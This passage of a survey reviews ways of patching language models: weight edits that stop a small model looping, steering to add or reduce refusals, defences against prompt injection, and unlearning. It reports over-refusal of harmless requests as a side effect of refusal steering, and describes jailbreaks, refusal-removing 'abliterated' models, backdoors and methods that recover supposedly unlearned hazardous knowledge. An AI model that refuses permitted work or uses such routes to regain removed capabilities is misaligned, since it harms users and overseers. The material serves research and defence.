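Barry kept the layers and the loop direction but chose the neurons by solving an optimisation problem, which took a few minutes. The aim was to find the smallest changes that push the model away from $u$ on looping text and leave useful reasoning almost untouched. With eight neurons per layer instead of 64, Barry's edit scored 51.7 percent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra's edit in the same test. The score was 47.8 percent when the direction came from Qwen's own answers instead of the invented texts. ZhiW, who showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, also found that the short invented texts were the better source. Training the part of the edit that sets the strength of the push improved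 the edit further.

Syed tested ordinary training restricted to equally few weights, a comparison the original study lacked. Syed collected correct answers that Qwen had given with thinking off, rewrote them in the thinking format, and trained only the weights with the largest gradients, where a small change would help most. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4 percent on MATH-500. Training 140 weights raised the score to 39.0 percent, and training 1,398 raised it to 42.9 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for 1,398 randomly chosen weights. But training 139,750 randomly chosen weights, about as many as GPT-6 Astra changed, reached 43.4 percent, so a patch of that size can stop the loops wherever its weights are in the model.

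Syed's patches mostly act on the first three layers, far from layers 15 and 19. Many networks add constants called bias terms to their calculations, but this model's layers have none. Instead, during training, some neurons whose activations hardly vary came to serve the same purpose, so changing their output adds almost the same vector at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked about as well as the version of the patch limited to those neurons.

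Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave a similar task to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, which changed Qwen's output by making its choice of words more random and adjusting the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. MATH-500 rose from 6.7 to as much as 58.1 percent, and IFEval from 22.2 to 54.2 percent. The extra randomness alone produced about a third of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of it on IFEval. This weakens the case that GPT-6 Astra's threefold gain in instruction following came from a general improvement, since getting the model out of its loops may be enough.

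### A cause or a symptom

Looping was the immediate cause of failure on most of the unanswered mathematics problems, and GPT-6 Astra's edit largely removed the looping. The edit acts more selectively than a constant push. Syed found that the edited neurons wrote 40 to 56 percent more along the loop direction when the model was looping than when it went on to finish.

The edit probably doesn't remove whatever makes Qwen loop. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 stops the neurons in both layers from writing along $u$, but this worked on at most a third of the practice problems. Reversing the signal worked much better, which suggests that the edit compensates for something happening elsewhere. Patches at the beginning, middle and end of the network also succeeded, which supports the same explanation.

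The patches also leave the model with different faults, which become visible when the token limit changes. Syed ran both edits with the original study's settings and counted only finished, correct answers.

| MATH-500, finished and correct | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's edit | 6.7% | 52.1% |
| Syed's 1,398-weight edit | 39.5% | 45.7% |

With GPT-6 Astra's edit, the median answer takes 23,000 tokens, so a user with a tight token limit would hardly notice the repair. A third of the answers never finish, and 76.8 percent of those that do are right. With Syed's edit, 87.6 percent of answers finish, but only 52.2 percent of those are right, perhaps because the edit makes the model stop too early.

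Combining the two edits shows why patches need testing together. GPT-6 Astra's edit plus a larger, 139,750-weight version of Syed's scored 49.7 percent, below GPT-6 Astra's edit alone. Halving the strength of Syed's part raised the score to 62.2 percent. That figure is probably a little too high, because Syed chose the strength on MATH-500 itself. It is still well above the scores with thinking off, which suggests that the thinking mode had some ability to recover.

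### What nobody checked

A model that fails at almost everything in thinking mode has little there for a patch to break. Regressions should be easier to find with thinking off, where Qwen worked reasonably well before. Syed ran this test:

| Qwen3.5-0.8B, thinking off | Unedited | GPT-6 Astra's edit | Syed's 139,750-weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 41.0% | 37.2% | 40.4% |
| GSM8K | 55.5% | 57.3% | 54.9% |
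| HumanEval | 34.1% | 36.6% | 29.3% |

The larger drops were 3.8 points on mathematics for GPT-6 Astra's edit and 4.8 points on code for Syed's, but neither is statistically clear. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a real loss of several points could easily go undetected.

The published tests of GPT-6 Astra's edit cover mathematics, instruction following, code and spatial reasoning, but not factual knowledge, languages other than English, long conversations or refusals of dangerous requests. A patch meant to stop endless second-guessing might also suppress useful rechecking, such as noticing an arithmetic mistake. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra search for new edits to Qwen. The best one for mathematics changed 1,023 weights so that the model favoured words like "Therefore" over words like "Wait". According to the search log, this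 edit did not perfectly separate repeated doubts from useful reasoning.

### Counting what a repair breaks

An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. Engineers who repaired image classifiers dealt with this problem before language models became common. Two of their tools, Arachne and NeuRecover, identify weights suspected of causing errors and search for better values, scoring each candidate by how many images it corrects and how many it newly gets wrong. NeuRecover also uses records from the classifier's training to select which weights to leave unchanged. Neither tool needs to determine why the classifier failed, so even a repair that causes no new errors in testing may leave the underlying cause in place.

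A negative flip is a test item that the old model got right and the patched model gets wrong. Hu and colleagues counted negative flips for the 1,023-weight edit on 1,152 practice questions. The edit repaired 377 questions and broke 19, raising the number of correct answers from 126 to 484. Although the net gain was large, the 19 broken questions were 15 percent of those the model had answered correctly before the edit.

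Syed's larger edit repaired 605 GSM8K questions in thinking mode and broke 44, about a quarter of those the unedited model had answered correctly. On HumanEval it repaired 14 problems and broke 20, so 34 results changed for a net loss of six. Some of these changes are noise, because the model picks its words partly at random and would answer some questions differently on a second run. To find out how many, a developer would have to run the unedited model twice and count the results that changed.

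Negative flips matter more in a model that already works. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-9B, which answers 97.7 percent of MATH-500 correctly. The best candidate edit gained 30 points on practice questions but lost 0.35 points on the real test. Candidates for medical questions and general knowledge gained 5 to 7 points on practice questions and lost about one point each on the real tests. GPT-6 Astra had rejected all three before those tests and kept the original weights, as it did in six of the 16 searches. In at least some of those searches, the gain had shrunk or vanished when it tried the edit on fresh practice questions.

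## Experiments on steering as a safety fix

Steering can make a model refuse dangerous requests that it used to answer, and the model usually still refuses when those requests are reworded in most ways. Steering also tends to make the model refuse harmless requests or to weaken unrelated abilities. How much damage it does depends heavily on the method and the model, and a developer who checks only an exam score or only refusals will miss some of it.

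### Making the vector

A developer usually builds the refusal vector from activations at one layer, often at the prompt's last token, by subtracting the average over answered prompts from the average over refused ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for prompt $x$, $R$ is the batch the model refused, and $A$ is the batch it answered.

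The vector includes every average difference between the batches. If the refused prompts are all dangerous and the answered ones all harmless, $r$ represents both refusal and dangerous topics. Canesse and colleagues, who built PatchBench to test steering as a repair, avoided this in two ways. For two of their four methods, they used only dangerous prompts and compared those the model refused with those it answered. For the other two, they used each harmless prompt twice, followed once by words of refusal and once by words of compliance. For these methods, the vector is the main direction in which the paired activations differ.

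Steering adds $\alpha r$ to the activations, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Canesse and colleagues did this in the middle half of the layers and chose $\alpha$ by trial on separate prompts. The values ranged from 0.25 for Mistral 7B to 550 for Gemma 3 4B, so a strength that works in one model can't be assumed to work in another.

### Four ways to apply it

Activation Steering (AST), the simplest method, adds the same vector on every prompt, dangerous or not. Canesse and colleagues included it mainly as a control.

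CAST adds $\alpha r$ only when the current activations at one layer match a second vector closely enough to exceed a threshold. The developer makes this second vector from 1,500 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts.

AdaSteer instead varies the steering strength by prompt. For each dangerous prompt that the model answered, the developer finds the smallest push that produces a refusal. The developer then fits a straight line to these results and uses it to predict how large a push a new prompt needs, based on the prompt's position along the refusal direction. Some harmless prompts will now get refusals too, so the developer uses them to fit a second vector that counteracts the push.

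AlphaSteer borrows the null-space idea from AlphaEdit. A projection matrix $P$ removes the directions in which the activations of sampled ordinary prompts mostly lie, and a second matrix $\Delta$ turns whatever is left into a push towards refusal:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta P h$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the second was zero for every sampled ordinary prompt. AlphaSteer would then ignore the first number and scale the refusal vector by the second. If a dangerous prompt at $(2, 1)$ received the full vector, an ordinary prompt at $(5, 0)$ would receive none of it. A harmless question about a pipe shelf might sit at $(2, 0.8)$ because it resembles the dangerous prompt, and it would receive 80 percent of the vector. AlphaSteer therefore strongly protects prompts like the sampled ones, but can give little protection to harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

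### How PatchBench works

Canesse and colleagues first had to find dangerous prompts that models actually answered, because a prompt the model already refuses leaves nothing to repair. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, removed duplicates and unsuitable items, and ran the remaining 15,314 on eight open models. They used WildGuard, a classifier that detects unsafe responses and refusals, to select 6,380 candidates. A language model then ranked each model's candidates by comparing them in pairs. The team read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, for a total of 400 confirmed failures. Each is an answer with enough practical detail to help someone cause harm. About three quarters concern weapons or computer attacks.

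For each failure, the language model Mistral Large wrote 29 neighbours, made up of the 19 harmful variants and ten harmless questions. Five of the harmless questions keep the form of the original request but give it an innocent purpose, and the other five reuse its alarming words in an innocent context.

The harmful neighbour correction score is the percentage of the original prompt and its 19 variants that the model refuses. The benign neighbour preservation score is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbours that the model does not refuse. The main experiment covers four of the eight models, with 50 failures per model. Every method made one patch per model, not one per failure. Each table cell gives the correction score, then the preservation score.

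| Correction / preservation (%) | Unpatched | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

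Before patching, the models answered every original prompt but refused 18 to 40 percent of the prompts in each full set, so the failures already depended on wording. All four methods greatly raised the refusal rate, but none brought it to 100 percent. With CAST, Gemma still did not refuse more than 40 percent of the dangerous prompts.

AST shows that a small gain in refusing dangerous prompts can come with a much larger increase in refusing harmless ones. With AST, Qwen refused 3.1 percentage points more of the dangerous prompts than with AlphaSteer, but also 27.4 points more of the harmless neighbours. Gemma with AST refused more than 70% of the harmless neighbours.

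AlphaSteer on Qwen is the best result in the table. It more than doubled refusals of dangerous prompts, while the score on harmless ones fell from 98.6 to 94.2 percent. AdaSteer on Gemma also made a large repair with a moderate loss. Steering can therefore be fairly selective, but the same AlphaSteer recipe lowered Llama's score on harmless prompts by 23 points. These regressions appeared even though the tuning prompts included harmless neighbours of the same kinds. A developer who tuned only on dangerous requests would probably get worse results.

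### Damage that the exam misses, and damage that only the exam shows

Canesse and colleagues also gave each patched model the MMLU exam.

| Change in MMLU score (points) | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −20.81 | −3.44 | −2.50 | −4.88 |
| Mistral-7B | −21.62 | −1.16 | −11.85 | −10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.20 | −0.07 | −5.81 | −2.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −17.20 | −0.52 | −4.00 | −10.20 |

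The CAST result on Llama is still the clearest reason not to rely on the exam score, which hardly moved while preservation fell by 26 points. On Gemma, CAST lowered the exam score by half a point and preservation by 22 points.

The opposite also happened with AdaSteer, which lowered Mistral's exam score by nearly 12 points but its preservation score by only about three. With AlphaSteer, the two measures ranked the models in exactly opposite orders. Llama's exam score fell the least and its preservation score the most, while Mistral showed the reverse. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that neither test can substitute for the other. The preservation score counts only refusals, so a wrong or garbled answer to a harmless question still gets full marks.

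*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found damage that refusals don't explain. The researchers amplified refusal features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, in Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini. The model refused more safe prompts, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell although it refused none of the exam questions. Steering an unrelated feature lowered the scores in a similar way, so at least some of the harm seems to come from pushing the activations, whatever the direction represents.

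### Refusing the words or the form

Each kind of harmless neighbour tests for a different mistake. In lexical over-refusal, the patched model reacts to alarming words. If the developer had patched the pipe-bomb answer, the model might refuse to say when police first used robots to defuse pipe bombs. In structural over-refusal, the model reacts to the form of the request, for example by refusing to help a customer build a pipe shelf.

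AlphaSteer mostly caused the structural mistake in Llama and rarely the lexical one, which alarming words trigger, so a developer who tested only innocent questions containing the word "bomb" would have missed most of the damage. CAST caused the structural mistake more often in Llama and the lexical one more often in Gemma. AST frequently caused both in several models.

### How far these scores can be trusted

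The size of a regression depends on which model generates the harmless neighbouring prompts. With prompts from GPT-4o, CAST's preservation score on Llama fell from 98.2 to 60.6 percent, a loss of 38 points, compared with 26 points with prompts from Mistral Large. Canesse and colleagues describe their results as stable across the two generators, which is true of the methods' average ranking but not of the size of this loss.

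WildGuard, which classifies the responses, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6 percent of a sample of 202 responses. It missed 11 of the 78 that the annotators labeled as refusals and wrongly flagged four others, so the true rate of over-refusal is probably a little higher than the table shows.

The four models in the table are small. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion weights, the trade-off persisted but the methods ranked differently. AlphaSteer had the highest correction score (79.7 percent) and the lowest preservation score (74.8 percent). AST, the least selective method on the small models, preserved 94.5 percent of harmless behaviour but corrected only 62.5 percent of the dangerous prompts. Rankings from small models are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for a large one.

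### Making a model refuse less

A developer whose chatbot refuses harmless requests, such as explaining shelves, might try steering it to refuse less. Goyal and Daumé tested this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* on four models with up to eight billion weights. Besides the repair itself, they checked three things: general ability, refusal of plainly harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests with a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's safety training.

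All the methods in the table below were meant to preserve proper refusals. The difference-of-means method included refusals of harmful requests among its examples of good behaviour. Partial orthogonalisation makes one vector for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, then removes from the first whatever it shares with the second.

| Llama, 8 billion weights | Unsteered | Difference of means | Partial orthogonalisation |
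|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but alarming requests answered (OR-Bench) | 43% | 58% | 100% |
| MMLU | 55% | 48% | 54% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55% | 27% | 30% |

Partial orthogonalisation performs well in the first three rows. The model answers all the harmless requests that sound alarming, its exam score barely changes, and it handles harmful requests almost as safely as before. But when a jailbreak precedes the harmful requests, safe responses drop by 25 points. Safe responses to jailbroken requests dropped in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points.

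This is a hidden regression in a safety property that the developers had deliberately protected. The unsteered Llama was already weak against jailbreaks and the patch made it weaker, but the ordinary safety test did not detect the change.

### Side effects on bias, flattery and politics

Researchers noticed early on that steering one social attitude in a model can change another. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Steering did little harm to the model's exam scores within a moderate range of strengths, which was the same for every feature, but scores dropped sharply beyond that range.

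Even inside that range, the effects were hard to predict. Turning up a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent and its age-bias score by 13 percent. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9 percent. The text that activates a feature shows when the model uses it, but doesn't reliably predict the effects of turning it up.

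Steering with a feature for presenting multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias on all nine dimensions tested, including by 17 percent for age, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. All these measurements came from multiple-choice questions, and the 29 features tested are a tiny sample of the millions the autoencoder found.

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in models that had only been through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, but the overall bias score, an average, did not show this.

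Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for such effects more widely. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to remove refusals, reduce invented or contradictory statements, or reduce bias, and measured everything else on 18 datasets. Their entanglement score is the typical change on the $n$ datasets that the developer was not trying to affect:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

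The score squares the changes, so improvements count as much as deterioration. It measures how much a patch affects performance outside its target, which is not quite the same as how much harm it does.

Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, had the largest losses, at up to 76 percent. Reasoning changed by less than 2 percent in every case. Steering against false statements moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Removing refusals often damaged moral judgement in Llama but hardly did so in Qwen. Removing refusals is an attack, so its side effects shouldn't count against steering that adds them. Siu and colleagues left out steering that adds refusals because earlier work had found that it leads to blanket refusal.

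The stability of reasoning seems to conflict with the large exam losses in PatchBench. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and for false statements. Such a filter is useful and takes little compute, though the patches that passed it still disturbed social behaviour.

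CAST-style conditional steering also helped in most cases. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering and caused about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It worked badly for bias because bias questions resembled ordinary instructions, so the condition triggered when it should not have. On Llama, even conditional steering against statements that contradict a supplied text made the model much more biased and left it partly willing to answer harmful requests.

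Earlier studies discussed in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that similarity between steering vectors poorly predicts such effects. Making two vectors perpendicular does not stop steering one behaviour from disturbing the other. The 2026 paper instead trains a model to forecast interactions among 67 behaviours from runs of the unsteered model, and it allows the effect of behaviour A on behaviour B to differ from the effect of B on A.

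Side effects also depend on the strength of the steering and the language of the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and training, on Gemma models with two and nine billion weights. Most of the targets were ordinary concepts, not safety faults. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects, and no steering method produced a larger intended effect than prompting without also doing more damage. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often survived, but answers lost more fluency and relevance than they did in English. A developer who changes the strength should also repeat the tests, because Hewitt showed that the same vector can do something different at another strength.

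### When the model has to write

Many steering studies test models on questions with two answer choices, A and B. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a popular steering method, also builds its vector from such questions. Results from these tests may not apply to chatbots, which write their own answers.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared multiple-choice tests with tests of written answers for published CAA vectors on two models. The refusal vector made the models choose refusal much more often on multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in their written answers. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, showed no gain on multiple-choice questions but a clear gain in written answers. Relying on multiple-choice tests can therefore lead developers to accept a patch that doesn't work in written answers or reject one that does.

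*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found similar mismatches. Judges gave unsteered written answers a refusal score of 2.62, and steering towards refusal lowered it slightly, to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 did not finish. In 12 of 288 matched sets, at least one answer was still running after 4,096 tokens, and the researchers removed those sets before scoring. The reported averages therefore leave out some of the worst damage, which a test that asks for a single letter can't detect.

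In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) encountered the same blind spot while trying to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. More than 9,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. Most come from individuals, and users can't easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

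Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion weights. A direction derived from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method. The team also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A user could therefore fail to disable a backdoor, impair the model and still see acceptable benchmark scores.

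### Steering only part of the input

Steering works best when the software can identify exactly where to apply it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses steering against prompt injection, in which an AI agent obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. The method compares episodes in which the model followed such an instruction with episodes in which it resisted, and derives a direction for treating text as a command. It then subtracts that direction from every token that comes from a tool, such as the text of a retrieved email, but not from the user's own words.

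Unlike CAST, this patch doesn't depend on detecting whether a prompt looks dangerous, because the software already tracks which tokens came from a tool. An input with no tool results runs exactly as it did before, which is a much firmer guarantee of locality than an activation threshold can offer.

Russinovich also required evidence that the direction caused the behaviour. Subtracting it had to make the model follow fewer injected instructions, and adding it had to make the model follow more, without stopping the model from acting altogether. Most candidate directions failed the screening. Two of them distinguished attacks cleanly but had no effect when used for steering. Russinovich could test only subtraction on one of the five final models, because that model already followed every injected instruction in the test.

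Before the patch, attacks on held-out examples succeeded 21 to 100 percent of the time across the five open models, which have 8 to 106 billion weights. With the patch, they succeeded 0 to 17 percent of the time, and the models kept 93 to 100 percent of their performance on ordinary tasks. An attacker who adapted to the defence still succeeded about 18 percent of the time on the two models tested most thoroughly, down from about 70 percent.

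Harmless emails and web pages are steered the same way as malicious ones and, as this design would suggest, the remaining regressions were larger on some tasks that required the model to reason about their contents. Steering largely stops an injected instruction from making the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice, but it gives only partial protection when the agent makes a legitimate call and the attacker changes a detail, such as the recipient of a payment. In that case, Russinovich could detect the model's decision only as it wrote the detail, after it had finished reading the steered text.

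## Whether the old behaviour is gone or only suppressed

The edits that stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from looping probably left the cause of the loops in place. That may not matter to users who only want a finished answer, but the difference between removing and suppressing a behaviour matters much more to a school that wants a homework assistant with no knowledge of explosives. If a patch only blocks knowledge that is still in the weights, the assistant can pass every test and still give a dangerous answer later. The block might fail when the school trains the model on its own chemistry lessons, when an engineer compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, or when a pupil words a question oddly.

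Activation steering only suppresses the old behaviour, because it doesn't change the weights. Editing the weights could in principle overwrite that behaviour, but most of the edits and unlearning methods that researchers have examined closely don't seem to do so.

### Recovering facts after ROME and MEMIT edits

Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the original facts in models edited with ROME or MEMIT. One such edit might replace radium with krypton as the element Marie Curie discovered. The team trained a mask $K$, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix $\hat W$, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

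$$W_{\text{masked}} = \hat W \odot K$$

Each entry in the mask is either zero, which deletes a weight, or one, which keeps it. The team trained the mask to make the old answer more probable than the new one while deleting few weights and otherwise keeping the model's behaviour close to the unedited model's. They trained one mask for each combination of method and model on 3,000 CounterFact edits, then tested it on edits not used in training.

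| Edits not used in training | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Old answer more probable than new | Top answer same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

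Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2 percent of cases, and in less than 2 percent for five of the six combinations. The mask had no information about the new subjects, so the recovered answers must have come mostly from what was left in the model. The test edits covered the same ten relations as the training edits, though, so the mask might do worse on other kinds of facts.

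The edits suppress the old fact by overpowering it. In GPT-2 XL, ROME makes the edited block's contribution to the answer about 35 times as strong as normal. Attention blocks in later layers then rely far too heavily on that signal, which the paper calls overattention, while the later feed-forward blocks behave much as before. The same pattern appears in Llama, but the increase in attention comes several layers later. In both models, the mask removes this increase and the old answer returns.

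This supports Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. It could also explain why edits often fail to update implied facts, since the override may not apply when a question leads the model to the old fact by another route. *One Mask to Rule Them All* cites earlier work by Xie and colleagues in which edited models went back to the original fact under adversarial prompts, without any further change to the weights.

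The paper slightly overstates its result by calling the mechanism necessary. When the team kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent, so more than a third of the edits still worked. The team didn't test AlphaEdit, which may behave differently.

### How unlearning hides knowledge

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain material. Many of them are less targeted than ROME because they adjust weights throughout the model by further training, but they raise the same question of whether the old behaviour is gone or only suppressed.

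Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had been through unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge. Some of the models scored close to 25 percent, the same as guessing. But when Shone and Dunlap dropped the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The figures here come from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study.

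The study describes two ways of hiding an answer. One resembles a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as the trigger. When the model reads such text, the changed neurons add a disturbance that scrambles the later computation. They do little on other text, so scores on general exams stay high. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, had already described this in RMU, a widely used unlearning method. It reports that RMU mostly floods the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts, and that removing the junk restores most of the model's coherence. The methods that look most successful on the usual test seem to hide answers in this backdoor-like way.

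Other methods block the answer near the output. These include NPO, SimNPO, TAR and gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make unwanted text less likely. The right answer appears to form partway through the model, and the last few layers suppress it. Neurons that were already active on all kinds of text become 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with TAR.

Even the test without letters can miss hidden knowledge. After unlearning with K-FADE or CUT, the right answer came first only 32 to 47 percent of the time. 新智元 reports that the figure rose to between 72 and 84 percent when the researchers cancelled part of the disturbance that unlearning had introduced.

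Ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is much easier than writing it out, let alone using it in an attack. The 14 models have kept some of the knowledge, but the test can't measure how useful that knowledge would be to an attacker.

Stopping an ordinary model from recalling a fact takes a fairly broad change. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap switched off the neurons that contributed to 18 individual facts, and 15 of the facts required switching off between 44 and 273 neurons. After they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. Borges, also a celebrated Latin American writer, fits the remaining clues. But a believable wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is gone either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that unlearned models typically invent answers about forgotten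 material, even though the real answer can often be recovered.

### What changes with more data

Besides leaving the target recoverable, unlearning can miss related knowledge altogether. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, compared editing and unlearning on 13 open models with 1 to 123 billion weights, using between one and 10,000 training examples. They treat both as the same optimisation problem:

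$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{pres}} + \lambda_2 R$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the new weights. The first term penalises a model that misses the desired new behaviour, the second penalises changes to answers that should stay the same, and the third penalises large changes to the weights. The desired behaviour is a new answer for an edit and, for unlearning in the usual sense, a response that favours no answer.

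The test questions form a hierarchy, with "What is the DNA double helix?" at the top, its effect on molecular biology in the middle, and the date of its discovery at the bottom. Edits tended to spread too far and alter related knowledge by accident, especially when they changed something near the top. Unlearning tended to spread too little, so related knowledge remained. Editing needed fewer examples to work but made the models less reliable on unfamiliar and adversarial questions. Unlearning did less damage elsewhere, but it was also less effective at changing the target.

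Past some point, adding more data could make the updated answers contradict the rest of what the model produced. Editing was more prone to this because it enforces the local change even when that makes the model less consistent overall. Some subjects, such as history, were harder to update than others.

Luo and colleagues used one editing method, AlphaEdit, and one unlearning method, ReLearn, so the contrast between editing and unlearning may partly reflect those two methods. Their version of unlearning also redirected the model to a replacement fact, so the results are better evidence of how far a change spreads than of whether the original fact is gone.

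### When the knowledge comes back

Prompts alone can sometimes recover information that a model was meant to unlearn. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. According to 何 (2026), in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, adversarial prompts recovered the target information in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of attempts on models that had undergone fine-tuning-based unlearning, compared with 87.5 percent on a model with no unlearning. Multiple-choice prompts were the least effective, so the field's heavy use of multiple-choice tests may lead it to underestimate what models retain. In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because the model had learned the invented facts in English and might never have been able to state them well in other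 languages.

Further training can undo unlearning even when nobody intends it to. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text that overlapped to varying degrees with the forgotten material. Every set of texts restored some of the knowledge, and sets with more overlap restored more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to shared syntax as the underlying cause of such failures. If that is right, a company can't rule out the problem by checking that its training data covers a different topic.

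*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces the unlearning method K-FADE and reports that none of the methods tested withstood fine-tuning. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, nearly all of the suppressed performance on hazardous biology questions returned after brief further training. K-FADE resisted best when the fine-tuning text was general encyclopedia articles, but not when it was related to the topic.

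Training on harmless text can bring back unlearned knowledge because a model uses some of the same weights for different texts. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which unlearning lowers the probability of the unwanted answer but leaves the structure behind it intact. Training on a related text then adjusts some of the same weights and can raise that probability again, even though the text contains none of the unlearned material. The theory covers only knowledge acquired during fine-tuning, and most hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining.

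Compression could have a similar effect. Quantisation, the usual way to shrink a model, rounds its weights to a coarser set of values. Suppose it rounds them to the nearest tenth. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. A patch that makes small changes to many weights is more likely to be lost this way than one that makes large changes to a few. Rounding can also enlarge a change. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.54 to 0.56, the rounded values are 0.5 and 0.6. How much of the old behaviour returns in a real model depends on the rounding scheme and the patch, so the developer has to repeat the tests on the compressed version.

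### Where suppression may be enough

Many patches are worth making even if they only suppress the old behaviour. A company that updates the name of its chief executive doesn't need to erase the old name from the model, as long as customers stop seeing it. Suppression may also be acceptable for dangerous knowledge if users can reach the model only through the company's own service and can't change its weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* supports this with a practical argument. A provider that fine-tunes an unlearned model can add the K-FADE update to the weights again afterwards with little extra work. This also works when customers submit the training data, as long as the provider keeps the resulting model on its own computers.

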